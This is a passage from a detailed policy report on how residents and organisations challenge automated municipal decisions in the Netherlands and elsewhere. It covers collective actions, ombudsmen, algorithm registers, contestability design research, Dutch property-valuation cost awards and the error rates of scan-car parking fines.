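Article 80(2) is more useful against a faulty system, because it lets member states allow organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice held that such an organisation need not name a particular person whose rights the company had infringed. A group could then challenge a city's scoring system without finding a recipient who knew her score. But member states don't have to offer this option, and it doesn't cover compensation.

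Both forms of action under Article 80 concern the handling of personal data, so a win may stop the city from using a score but leaves earlier benefit decisions in place. The EU's directive on collective actions for consumers is seldom an alternative because it covers businesses, not a city that issues fines or pays benefits.

### Ombudsmen and auditors who choose their subjects

Many ombudsmen, including the Dutch National Ombudsman and the French Defender of Rights, can open an investigation on their own initiative. This power is well suited to risk scores because people who don't know that a city scored them won't complain. An ombudsman can ask for the selection figures for the whole city and look for patterns that no one person could see.

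Not every ombudsman can investigate without a complaint. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman needs one to begin, though it can then extend the investigation to other people whom the same fault may have affected. A 2019 act allowed the Welsh ombudsman to start without a complaint, and the ombudsman has used that power to examine how three councils assessed homeless people. That inquiry wasn't about software, but the method would transfer easily to automated decisions.

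City auditors have a similar freedom. They report to the council, have access to internal documents and can return to a subject. Rotterdam's auditor returned to one at the council's request, and its second report was still critical but much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. In Sweden, Gothenburg's auditors examined the school placements the city had made by straight-line distance.

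An auditor's recommendations, like an ombudsman's, are not binding. Rotterdam's executive accepted the auditor's recommendations, and the model was on hold within months, but a city where the majority supported the system could have ignored the same report.

### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list meant to show which systems an authority uses. By April 2026, more than 500 Dutch public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in the national register, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). That averages fewer than three each, which seems low for a group that includes large cities.

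Gaps in registration are easier to see with scan cars, because the cars are visible on the street. In its April 2026 study, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that fewer than half of the municipalities it examined had registered their scan cars. Nationally, at least 40 municipalities were using the cars and at least 15 had registered them. The regulator called on the rest to register soon and announced a check of all municipalities for 1 July 2026.

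Some cities edited their entries around that date. Maastricht, which has used a scan car since December 2024, made its latest edit on 25 June, and Delft made its latest on 14 July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*. Either city may have registered much earlier.

An entry can also point readers to the wrong problem. The risk Maastricht describes is a misread number plate. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that plate recognition is generally accurate, and that wrongful fines often result from what the photographs don't show, such as the driver unloading. A councillor who relied on the entry might ask about the cameras but not about how many fines the city had to cancel.

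Motorists may not think to look in the register. The regulator found that most parking fines include too little information about the scan car's role for people to know that an algorithm was involved. The register is a convenient starting point for journalists, councillors and associations, but they will usually also need the evaluation reports, impact assessments and error figures.

### Delay, money and compensation

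Critics of the collective route reply that it is slow, and a French case supports them. In August 2019, La Quadrature du Net and three other associations challenged a 2010 decree on a state data system for tracking illegal downloads before the Conseil d'État. The court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in an interim ruling (Conseil d'État, *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres*, 2021). It decided the case on 30 April 2026, more than six and a half years after it began (Conseil d'État, *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres*, 2026). If the benefits case took as long, the ruling would come in 2031.

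Complaints under the GDPR can also take years. La Quadrature du Net filed a set of them against large technology companies in 2018 on behalf of 10,000 people. In March 2026, its legal officer told a parliamentary inquiry that those passed to the Irish authority had still produced no result, and that a Luxembourg court had just annulled a fine of over €740 million against Amazon on procedural grounds (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026)).

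A public body can also replace its software while a court case is pending, as CNAF did. But delay is a weaker objection to the collective approach as a whole than to litigation, because some collective challenges, such as the audit in Rotterdam, don't require a court ruling. The SyRI case, which did go to court, took about two years.

The objection about money is harder to answer, because someone has to pay for lawyers, statisticians and often years of document requests. A challenge to a national system that scores millions of people can attract 25 organisations, while a challenge to a valuation model in a town of 40,000 may attract none, even if the model overvalues every ground-floor flat. Organisations also choose their cases for their own reasons, and might prefer a ban on scoring to the modest correction that would help most recipients. In smaller places, an auditor or ombudsman with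 a public budget is the more realistic channel.

Collective cases also rarely lead to compensation. The SyRI judgment ended the use of the legislation but awarded nothing to people whose data the system had processed. Since 2020 Dutch law has allowed organisations to claim damages for a group, but to do so they must meet stricter rules on funding and governance. A court can relax those rules for an organisation that brings a case on principle and doesn't seek damages.

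A recipient who has lost her benefit still needs to file her own objection, because neither a collective case nor a complaint to an ombudsman extends her deadline.

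## The view that challenge should be built into the service

Design researchers argue that a legal right to object is of little use unless the service itself invites people to dispute a result and someone answers them properly. A resident who receives a letter about a decision may have the right to object but do nothing, because she can't tell what the city thinks she did wrong or because the last official she rang couldn't help. The researchers want cities to plan for disputes while they design a system.

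Much of this research comes from Delft University of Technology and concerns Amsterdam. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) calls a system contestable if it is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, from first design to routine maintenance, and if the people it affects can argue with the officials who control it. A city that hears objections but never corrects the system meets only part of this definition.

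Computer scientists have paid more attention to recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better result, than to contestation. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while someone who contests it believes it was wrong. Advice to lower her household income would not help Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant whose city counted her absent son's salary, because she needs a way to say that the salary isn't part of that income.

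A resident challenging a decision also needs a rule to argue from. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Timothée Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a French model for detecting welfare fraud. The study distinguishes descriptive explanations of how a program reached its result from normative explanations of why that result is right. Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam published descriptive explanations, for example in its algorithm register, but showed less interest in justifying decisions.

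### Five mechanisms, and a parking website that has some of them

The design proposals come down to five mechanisms:

- The city tells the resident that software played a part in the decision.
- She can see the evidence the city holds on her case, such as photographs or register entries.
- She can add facts that the system lacks.
- A reviewer considers those facts and has the power to change the result.
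- Staff look for patterns in the disputes, and the city corrects the program or the policy when the same fault keeps coming up.

Amsterdam's parking enforcement, as Alfrink and colleagues described it in 2023, already included several safeguards for drivers. When a scan car found no payment or permit for a number plate, the driver had five minutes to pay. An inspector then checked four photographs for signs that the driver was unloading or waiting at a traffic light, and could send a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. Drivers who were fined could view the photographs of the car and its surroundings on a website and object there within six weeks.

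The photographs can help the city too. One official described showing a court what the camera car had captured and getting a favourable ruling.

### What people want to know

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes as short-term lets, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each participant saw a mock letter from their own city with a first warning for illegal letting. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave a phone number for objections. Near the end, it disclosed that the department used AI and referred the owner to an online register.

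The participants then saw an information sheet about the risk model Amsterdam had designed for holiday rentals. The Algorithm Register lists this model as no longer in use, but Yurrita and colleagues write that Amsterdam had not deployed it by January 2024, because the pandemic had delayed data collection.

All of them first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet listed weighted factors, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported the home was anonymous. This didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. An owner with a licence would struggle to rebut a street code, but she can answer a specific accusation by sending in the licence.

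Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, since they couldn't see how to use that in an objection. Those with more technical knowledge asked about the data and possible bias. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights or how the developers had built the model. Some participants also became more interested in the system when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, because it is hard to prove that you haven't.

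These answers support putting a short, concrete reason at the top of the letter, with technical detail further down for the few who can use it. They also suggest that notice alone does little. A few participants said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. A city could therefore link to its algorithm register in every letter and see little change in what people dispute.

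### Adding facts, and a reviewer who can act on them

Many of Yurrita's participants thought it unfair to have to correct the city's mistakes. One suggested that officials contact an owner and go through the reasons together before sending any warning. If the system had made a mistake, the reviewer would stop it from flagging that owner again.

Public housing offices near Boston similarly let applicants explain their circumstances before refusing them because of a criminal record, according to *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). The underlying study, *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024), covered two places where people, not algorithms, made the decisions. The researchers interviewed 15 applicants, case managers, lawyers and housing staff near Boston, and 29 people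 near Chennai in southern India, including 20 applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were seeking free land deeds so they could build homes.

A deputy director in Boston said that few applicants replied to the letters and wondered whether they had even received them. The office sent the letters by certified mail, which someone has to sign for, and applicants generally had ten days to respond. One employee waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to a homeless shelter, where people don't check their post regularly. She also used Google Translate for applicants she knew didn't speak English. Whether applicants got this help depended on which employee handled their case and what that employee knew about them.

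Karusala and colleagues suggest that software could prompt for more information whenever a case falls close to the cut-off. If the income limit were €1,500 a month and the program calculated €1,510, the applicant would get a question instead of a refusal. This is sensible for small discrepancies, but it would help less with a gross error, such as counting somebody else's whole salary, because the result would be far from the limit.

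New facts help only if the reviewer is free to act on them. Yurrita's participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with grey areas, and many also wanted a third party who was as well informed as the city but hadn't built the system. But a human reviewer may have little freedom in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that advises Dutch caseworkers on benefits. The algorithm register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but a civil society worker in the study pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality assurance staff check.

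This scenario is hypothetical, but it is plausible because people tend to agree with a program if disagreeing means writing a report. Alfrink and colleagues raised a related doubt about Amsterdam's enforcement systems, concluding that the human check there served legal compliance more than quality control. A designer who wanted reviewers to use their power could ask them for reasons whether they agree or disagree with the program, or not ask for reasons at all.

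### When many people report the same fault

Alfrink and colleagues made a two-minute film to explore how complaints could change a system. In the film, a camera car looks for rubbish in the street. The car makes people feel watched, mistakes other objects for rubbish, and becomes less reliable as conditions in the city change. Residents complain and discuss the problem with an official. The city then deletes personal data before transmission, adds a human check and keeps the model up to date. In 2022 the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants, ten of whom worked in innovation and research, and asked them about the obstacles to working this way.

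The civil servants described many obstacles. Complaints reached the city, but often nobody acted on them properly because responsibility was split between departments. The system for reporting faults to developers accepted reports from staff but not directly from residents. Contracts with suppliers typically ran for three years, so a new requirement might have to wait for the next tender. When a newly elected council changed a policy, nobody routinely updated the software that applied the old one.

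Several also worried about what they called reporting inequality. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. The real pilot that inspired the film was partly meant to correct this imbalance, but adjusting the cameras in response to complaints could bring it back. Other officials replied that a change prompted by one complaint is justified if it benefits most residents. A city could reduce the imbalance by also checking a sample of decisions that nobody disputed.

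The researchers used these interviews to develop a model with five feedback loops. In it, residents can contest an individual decision, the development of the software or the policy behind it, while developers and policy-makers each monitor the accumulated disputes. Amsterdam concentrated on individual objections and on consulting residents about new software, and the researchers thought monitoring in particular deserved more attention. In a follow-up study, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) gave an infographic based partly on this work to 18 practitioners in five workshops. The participants produced ten concept designs for making existing public systems more open to dispute. Designers can evidently work with the idea, but the workshops did not test whether a city can keep all five loops running.

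Better handling of disputes also has limits when the policy itself is flawed, as *Two Means to an End Goal* notes. If a welfare agency has decided to investigate poor families more often, a courteous reviewer can correct a mother's file but can't change the policy that led the agency to choose it. A collective challenge or a sympathetic councillor would help her more.

### Counsellors, lawyers and other intermediaries

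Karusala and colleagues found that in both India and the United States, clear information was seldom enough to get people through a dispute, and they also needed someone to help them. They call this help accompaniment, a term from the physician Paul Farmer's work on community health in Haiti and the United States. It means practical support that continues until the person receiving it, not the helper, considers the job done.

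Near Chennai, Irula coordinators from a local NGO prepared applications and went with applicants to government offices. At each follow-up they asked officials to sign a dated copy, so that nobody could later deny having received the application. When this failed, a lawyer stepped in. In one village, where families had plots but no working utilities, the local leader set up a water connection immediately after the lawyer made a credible threat to file a petition.

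One Boston applicant, a mother from El Salvador, was refused priority status and won her appeal with a case manager's help. She said afterwards that she still didn't understand why the office had turned her down, and that she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody. The case manager understood the refusal, which was enough for the appeal to succeed. Her case is evidence against the view that redress depends mainly on explaining decisions better to the people affected.

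Intermediaries also know which facts matter. A tenant about to lose her housing assistance might only apologise and promise that it won't happen again. One lawyer said he would instead show that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and present a plan to adjust the treatment, which gives the housing office a reason to change its decision.

Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designed an interface for helpers like these to use in understanding and contesting the results of a welfare-fraud detection system. They worked with social counsellors in three stages, from information needs through rough sketches to a detailed prototype. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. The researchers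 found that explanations could help counsellors identify grounds for a dispute and discuss them with clients, but that human intervention remained crucial.

Technical explanations are probably more useful when designed for counsellors than when sent to everyone. Most of Yurrita's participants couldn't see what to do with a list of weights, but a counsellor who learns to read one can use that skill for dozens of clients. Finding enough counsellors is difficult, however. Near Boston, legal services were so scarce that most organisations concentrated on keeping people in their homes, and fewer helped applicants whom the housing office had refused.

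### Evidence from interviews and prototypes

Very little of this research shows that built-in challenge corrects more wrong decisions. The Amsterdam officials responded to a film, the homeowners to an invented letter and the counsellors to prototypes. Karusala's participants had been through real disputes, and some had won with help, but no algorithm had made the decisions they disputed. The researchers also recruited many of them through lawyers, case managers and an NGO, so the sample leans towards people who had already found support.

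Amsterdam's parking website is the best example of a working service. Alfrink and colleagues cite it approvingly, but they didn't measure whether it led to more successful objections. Some Dutch cities have other safeguards, such as limits on repeated fines, but these reduce harm without anyone having to object.

Yurrita and colleagues reply that scenarios are useful for studying a system that nobody has deployed yet, and that a city has to think about contestability at that stage if it wants to design for it. They cite research in which people's reactions in the laboratory were a good guide to their behaviour outside it, and they chose participants with a personal stake in rental rules. Karusala and colleagues defend their choice of settings by arguing that a city that doesn't understand the inequities in its existing procedures may make them worse when it automates. They accept that introducing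 an algorithm could change how people contest decisions.

The reply is convincing about what confuses people, because if participants can't use a list of weights in an hour-long paid interview, they are unlikely to manage it at home. It is much less convincing about how many people would object, or how often they would be right, because an interviewer had already got the participants to read the letter.

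A city could test this fairly cheaply by sending half of its parking fines with the photographs and a link for objections, sending the other half with the usual letter, and comparing how many motorists object and how many succeed. It would also need to check some undisputed fines in both groups to see how many errors still went unchallenged with the new letter.

If the new letter worked, the city would need staff to answer the objections. One Amsterdam official compared this to freedom of information requests, which staff were two years behind in handling, and the experts in *Two Means to an End Goal* feared that disputes would flood public agencies. Yurrita and colleagues discuss moving resources from first decisions to reviews, but warn that the work saved on decisions may not match the work added by reviews, especially if the system makes many mistakes. They write that a city that can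 neither supervise a system effectively nor give people a proper hearing might have to stop using the system.

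## The case for limiting individual challenges to mass decisions

A city that can't staff its reviews could also keep the system and try to reduce disputes, as the Dutch government has done with property valuation. Its case starts with the scale and cost of valuation. Municipalities revalue about 9.5 million properties every year, which cost €205 million in 2025, or €21.70 per property, according to the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). If a valuer visited every property at a hypothetical €200 per visit, the cost would be €1.9 billion.

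Administrators also think the result is fairer. Two valuers might disagree about identical neighbouring houses, while a model using the same sales data gives both the same value. If one owner then wins a reduction and the neighbour never objects, the neighbour pays more tax on an identical house. This argument holds as long as the model values the houses in that street accurately.

Staff who would otherwise value homes one by one or answer standard objections can check the data instead. The Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations, says it will make sure that municipalities use the time they save for these checks.

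### What it costs to find one wrong value

The values that owners received in early 2026 reflect prices on 1 January 2025. Software compares each home's floor area, plot, age and other features with those of homes that sold around that date. If terraced houses in one neighbourhood sold for about €3,600 per square metre, a house of 110 square metres is valued at €396,000. If the register wrongly lists 120 square metres, the value is €36,000 too high, and the owner overpays €36 a year at a tax rate of 0.1 per cent.

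Suppose also that one home in 20 has an error like this, and that a careful individual check costs €20. Checking every home would cost €400 for each error found. If only owners who suspect an error ask for a check, and a quarter of them are right, the cost per error found falls to €80. That is still more than twice the yearly overpayment, although correcting the floor area also prevents overpayment in later years.

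Administrators would therefore rather catch errors before the bill goes out. For the 2026 values, the Waarderingskamer examined 80 municipalities more closely and had to repeat all or part of the examination in about 15 of them because the valuations or the underlying data weren't good enough. Two municipalities could not send out their values until the end of March. This supervision helps owners who would never have objected. From the 2027 valuations, municipalities must also periodically check a home's recorded features with its owner before they set the value. Many municipalities already correct simple mistakes after a phone call, without a formal objection.

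### How agencies multiplied objections

Dutch law lets a resident recover the cost of professional help when an objection succeeds. The award is a standard sum, calculated in points for each procedural step, regardless of how long the work took. Agencies built a business on these awards by advertising to homeowners, objecting on their behalf and collecting the money if they won. COELO's *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), a report from a research centre on local public finance, notes that homeowners often paid nothing, even if the objection failed.

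The agencies had also automated their work. They filed objections and appeals on a large scale, according to *The Tax Division*, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad)'s summary of its work in 2025. Answering these took municipalities much more effort than filing them took the agencies. A municipality values homes in bulk, but in a dispute it must first show that one home's value is right, as *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021) explains.

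The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that agencies had received an estimated €12 million in 2019 and €17 million in 2020. By 2023 municipalities were paying €41 million a year in cost awards of all kinds. The Council of State warned the government that property and car tax cases were crowding out cases that mattered more to society.

Agencies could also earn money from delay. An owner in 's-Hertogenbosch lost his case about two valuations for 2020, but the court awarded him €500 because objection and appeal had together taken more than two years. After the municipality phoned him, he confirmed by email that he hadn't suffered at all and wasn't aware of having signed away any compensation. An appeal court upheld the award because judges presume distress in slow tax cases, partly to stop authorities from phoning people to ask about it. The Supreme Court dismissed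 the municipality's appeal on 27 November 2026, according to *Geen stress bij traag WOZ-bezwaar, toch €500 vergoeding* (2026) on Dagelijksestandaard.nl, a partisan news site.

### The 2024 law and the Supreme Court

Parliament responded with a law that took effect on 1 January 2024. Its stated purpose, in Staatsblad's *Wet herwaardering proceskostenvergoedingen WOZ en bpm* (2023), is to end overcompensation in disputes about property values and the tax on cars. Authorities and courts now multiply the standard award in property cases by a reduction factor, initially 0.25. The law also lowers damages for delay where the time limit began in 2024 or later. The authority must also pay the money into the resident's own bank account, as the government explained to the Tweede Kamer, so an agency has to collect it from its client.

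The Supreme Court soon complicated the sums. In July 2024 it set aside a separate rule that paid €310 per point for objections in tax cases, against €624 in other administrative cases, because the difference might be discriminatory (Polak (2024), in *HR*, passed the news on to tax staff at the Dutch water authorities). That doubled the base to which the factor applied. An amendment put to the Tweede Kamer that October halved the factor to 0.125, which almost exactly cancelled the increase:

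| Property objection, at 2024 rates | Rate per point | Factor | Award per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the new law, before the July ruling | €310 | 0.25 | €77.50 |
| After the July ruling | €624 | 0.25 | €156 |
| After the amendment | €624 | 0.125 | €78 |
| "Special" case | €624 | None | €624 |

The last row comes from a ruling of 17 January 2025. Agencies had argued that the law discriminated against them, since awards in other tax cases stayed the same. The Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. According to the Hoge Raad, the reduction is meant for a business model with all of these features:

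- The agency works on a no-win, no-fee basis.
- The client has to hand over the cost award.
- The agency litigates in such a way that the awards far exceed its reasonable costs.

If any of these is missing, the case is "special" and the normal award applies. The claimant's side has to prove this, and in April 2025 the court added that the proof must be beyond reasonable doubt (Mols and Witkam, 2026, *Webinar WOZ-jurisprudentie*).

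Later cases depended on what clients pay. In September 2025 the Supreme Court held that an agency charging €750 per car tax case was not working on a no-win, no-fee basis, though a symbolic fee would not be enough to show this. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion about a property agency that charged €349 for an objection and €494 for an appeal. The agency had shown with invoices and contracts that its clients ran a real financial risk.

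These rulings are a sensible way to identify agencies that depend on awards for their income, but they work less well for owners with little money. An agency that charges €349 in advance can claim eight times as much from the municipality as one that charges nothing, and owners who can't afford €349 need an agency that charges nothing.

The government has defended a similar cut for traffic fines. An appeal court objected to it, but the government told the Tweede Kamer in early 2025 that this hadn't changed its view.

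### Who stopped objecting

A large award for a small error isn't in itself a sign of abuse. A tax saving of €36 won't cover a professional's fee, so an owner who needs help will get it only if someone else pays, which is why the award exists. The official value can also affect an owner's income tax and the rent a landlord may charge, so more can be at stake than the property tax.

The government told the Tweede Kamer that about four in ten objections to home valuations succeeded at least in part. It was answering a question from the member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt about whether municipalities often set values too high. The Waarderingskamer's more recent figures are somewhat lower. The column for objections without an agency is the difference between the two columns before it.

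| Year | Homes under objection | Through no-win, no-fee agencies | Without one | Objections upheld | Court appeals about homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 | 33.7% | 23,600 |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 | 33.8% | 10,100 |
| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 | 30.2% | 10,400 |
| 2026 (early count) | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 | Known in 2027 | Known in 2027 |

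The housing market probably explains more of the steep fall in objections in 2024 than the law does. According to the Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024), average values rose by 17 per cent in 2023, when objections with and without an agency both more than doubled, and by just 2.8 per cent in 2024. *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2026), an academic column, suggests that the law was having the intended effect, but objections without an agency fell by 56 per cent in 2024 and agency objections by only 38 per cent, although the law was aimed at the agencies.

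The law's effect is much clearer in 2026. Although values rose by 10.6 per cent, agencies filed 36,000 objections, down from 152,000 at about the same point in 2025. The Waarderingskamer noticed that agencies had hardly advertised. Over the same period, objections without an agency rose from about 133,000 to 184,000. Some former clients seem to have objected on their own, so they may not have needed an agency. But the higher values would have prompted more objections anyway, and some of the increase may come from agencies that now charge fees.

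Even so, the total fell by 65,000. In 2025, 26.5 per cent of objections about homes led to a new value. At that rate, the missing objections would have changed the value of about 17,000 homes. That is a rough estimate, and informal corrections may have dealt with some of these homes.

The Waarderingskamer considers that residents still have good legal protection, since most municipalities are easy to reach and it saw no complaints about access on social media. However, it gives no figure for errors corrected informally, and owners who don't know that the register overstates the size of their home won't complain about it online. The regulator also points out that objections changed the value of fewer than 1 per cent of homes in 2025. This is little evidence that the other valuations were right, because nearly 97 per cent of owners didn't object.

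The totals don't show whether the owners who stopped objecting were poorer or less educated than those who continued. The Waarderingskamer reports only that groups of residents still differ in how willing they are to object. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the law did little harm if it mainly deterred owners who could have written their own objection letter.

The savings are real but smaller than claims about overloaded courts suggest. Between 2023 and 2025, the annual cost of running the valuations fell by €28 million and cost awards fell by €26.5 million. If the first figure includes the second, almost all of the saving came from lower awards rather than less staff time. The Supreme Court's backlog of tax cases grew by half in 2025, to 1,509, but only 167 of the 1,263 new cases were about property tax, compared with 235 about dividend tax.

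### What a proportionate procedure could keep

Jaeger (2023), a Dutch tax lawyer, accepted that the agencies cost the government millions and did little for residents, but opposed banning them. He wanted to penalise the bad ones financially and give the authorities a reason to fight only the cases that merit it. The second aim matters because a municipality that defends an obviously wrong floor area wastes as much of a judge's time as an agency that sends in a standard letter.

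For small sums, a city could start with a quick human check. The owner of the house with the wrong floor area would send in a floor plan, and an employee with the power to change the value would review it within, say, two weeks. A motorist could do the same with a parking receipt. Neither would need a hearing or an agency. If the employee refused the correction, the resident could still object and appeal, and would get a modest award for professional help if she won.

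The city would suspend collection of the disputed amount in the meantime. This costs little when the sums are small, and it means the city gains nothing by being slow.

Full hearings would remain for decisions with serious effects, and the American *Mathews* test tends to divide cases the same way. Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant, would get a hearing before her housing support stopped. But the amount can't be the only criterion. A €70 fine is serious for someone who gets one every day because a permit database is wrong. And if an error in a model setting, rather than in a single register entry, adds €36 a year to the bills of 5,000 owners, the total is €180,000 a year, and the city should examine the error as a dispute over that amount.

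People who seek an informal correction also risk objecting too late, as the title of *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* describes ("It was a nice conversation, but unfortunately your objection is too late"). An owner who phones the municipality in week two and waits for an answer can easily miss the six-week deadline. A legislature that wants people to phone first could pause the six-week period on the day they call.

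## Whether wronged residents object, and what objections correct

Nearly 97 per cent of Dutch homeowners don't object to their valuation, and nobody knows how many of those valuations are wrong. The evidence on parking is better, because motorists usually know whether they paid, and large cities receive around 100,000 objections a year. The most complete source is the April 2026 study of scan cars by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

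In late 2024 the authority sent questions to ten municipalities. One had no scan car, and the other nine replied. The authority also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. It wasn't checking whether the cities complied with the law. It doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily compare a city's answers with its published figures.

### From a scan to a fine

An enforcement officer drives the car through streets with paid parking. According to one supplier, a car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the national parking register, a shared database of permits and payments. If the register shows a valid right to park, the system deletes the photographs. If not, it sends the plate and photographs to a person to assess.

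In four of the nine cities, an official in an office always makes that assessment from photographs. Three send a colleague to the street when the photographs are unclear, and the other two always send an officer to the car. If the official decides to fine the owner, they click a button and the city sends a letter by post or to the owner's digital government mailbox.

Legally, this "fine" is a tax bill for the unpaid parking tax plus a charge for enforcement costs. National rules cap this charge at €78.80. The owner can object and appeal as with other Dutch decisions, though in most of the nine cities a contractor handles the objections for the city.

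### How 0.2 per cent becomes 15 or 18 per cent

Averaged over the nine cities, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines. Motorists object to two of these, and the city cancels one.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also estimated national totals. The surveyed cities issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024, and the authority scaled this up by population to the 40 largest municipalities:

| Scan cars in the Netherlands | Estimate per year |
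|---|---|
| Scans | 250–375 million |
| Fines | 3–5 million |
| Objections | 500,000–750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000–450,000 |

On these figures, motorists contest about one fine in six and win about 60 per cent of the time. The totals are rough and may be too high, because the sample includes two of the country's four largest cities but a much smaller share of the rest, and large cities issue more fines per resident. Each year, those two cities issue fines equal in number to 55 and 80 per cent of their populations, compared with 5 to about 40 per cent in five medium-sized cities.

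The cancelled fines can't include errors that nobody contested, so the authority assumed one more wrong fine per 1,000 scans, making two in total. It then compared two ways of expressing this result.

The false positive rate is the share of properly parked cars that get a fine anyway. Two in roughly 1,000 is 0.2 per cent, so a city could truthfully report that its system leaves 99.8 per cent of these drivers alone. The false discovery rate is the share of fines that are wrong:

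false discovery rate = wrong fines ÷ (wrong fines + correct fines)

Two wrong fines out of 11 is an error rate of 18 per cent. The authority gives 15 per cent, which fits another figure in its study, one fine for every 75 scans. At that rate, 1,000 scans lead to 13.3 fines, and two out of 13.3 is 15 per cent. With 370 million scans a year, two wrong fines per 1,000 scans come to about 750,000 a year.

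The false discovery rate is the more useful figure for someone who has just been fined, but half of the errors it counts are assumed. If everyone who objects to a wrong fine wins, the rate equals the share of fines cancelled divided by the share of wronged motorists who object. The nine cities cancelled about 9 per cent of their fines, and the authority's assumption implies that half of wronged motorists object. The rate would be 11 per cent if 80 per cent of them objected, and 36 per cent if only 25 per cent did.

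The study also can't show whether scan cars make more mistakes than officers on foot. The authority acknowledges in one chapter that its data are too incomplete for this comparison, but in its conclusions it writes, without data to support the claim, that the share of wrongful fines has risen sharply.

IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines* reports that 40 to 62 per cent of motorists who contest a fine succeed, which fits the study. DutchNews.nl's *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) instead says that 40 to 62 per cent of motorists "stay the course" and get their fine annulled. Readers could conclude from this wording that about half of all wronged motorists get redress, but the range excludes those who never objected, and the authority did not measure how many wronged motorists persist.

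### What counts as a wrong fine

The authority counts every cancelled fine as a wrong one. Amsterdam's figures for 2025 show how much this way of counting matters. They come from the city and appear in *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a chart by Agora Verkehrswende, a German think tank that wants German cities to adopt scan cars.

Amsterdam carried out about 62 million checks, and 1.2 per cent of them led to a fine. Motorists contested 17.7 per cent of the fines and won 63.9 per cent of those objections, so the city cancelled about 11 per cent of all fines, which is close to the national estimate. But the city attributes 81.1 per cent of the successful objections to drivers' mistakes that it forgave. It attributes 8.4 per cent to errors in scanning or interpreting the data, and 7.6 per cent to errors in the permit database or data transmission.

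By the city's classification, the cameras and the data together caused wrong fines in about 1.8 per cent of cases, not 11 per cent. Agora Verkehrswende also gives a reliability of 99.9 per cent, measured against all 62 million checks. This figure is correct but has the same weakness as the 0.2 per cent above, because nearly all of those checks were of cars whose drivers had paid.

"Forgiven" can be a misleading word, as figures from Rotterdam show. A television programme had named the city as having the most objections, and councillors asked for the reasons. The alderman for enforcement, Karremans (2024), in *Uitsplitsing redenen opgelegde parkeerboetes*, replied that in 2023 the city had issued about 600,000 fines, received 106,000 objections and upheld 76,500. He divided these into four groups:

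- In 9 per cent, the city had possibly made a mistake. The driver was unloading, someone was sitting in the car, or the camera had confused similar characters such as 5 and S.
- In 43 per cent, the driver had made a mistake but case law required the city to cancel the fine. Typically she had paid enough but entered the wrong number plate.
- In 19 per cent, the fine had gone to the wrong person, such as a rental company or the owner of a stolen car.
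- In 29 per cent, the city made an exception out of leniency, for example for a resident who had forgotten to renew a temporary permit.

Karremans described the 43 per cent as leniency too, and said the city was not to blame. An official who finds no payment for a plate can't know that the driver mistyped one letter. But the Dutch Supreme Court has ruled that such a fine cannot stand if the driver proves she paid. She is therefore entitled to the cancellation, but she loses the money if she doesn't claim it.

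The error rate for the same year's fines varies widely depending on which groups count as wrong. Each row below adds a group to the one above it.

| Definition of a wrong fine, Rotterdam 2023 | Fines | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| The city possibly made a mistake | 6,900 | 1.1% |
| Also: case law required cancellation despite the driver's mistake | 39,800 | 6.6% |
| Also: the fine went to the wrong person | 54,300 | 9.1% |
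| Also: the city was lenient | 76,500 | 12.8% |

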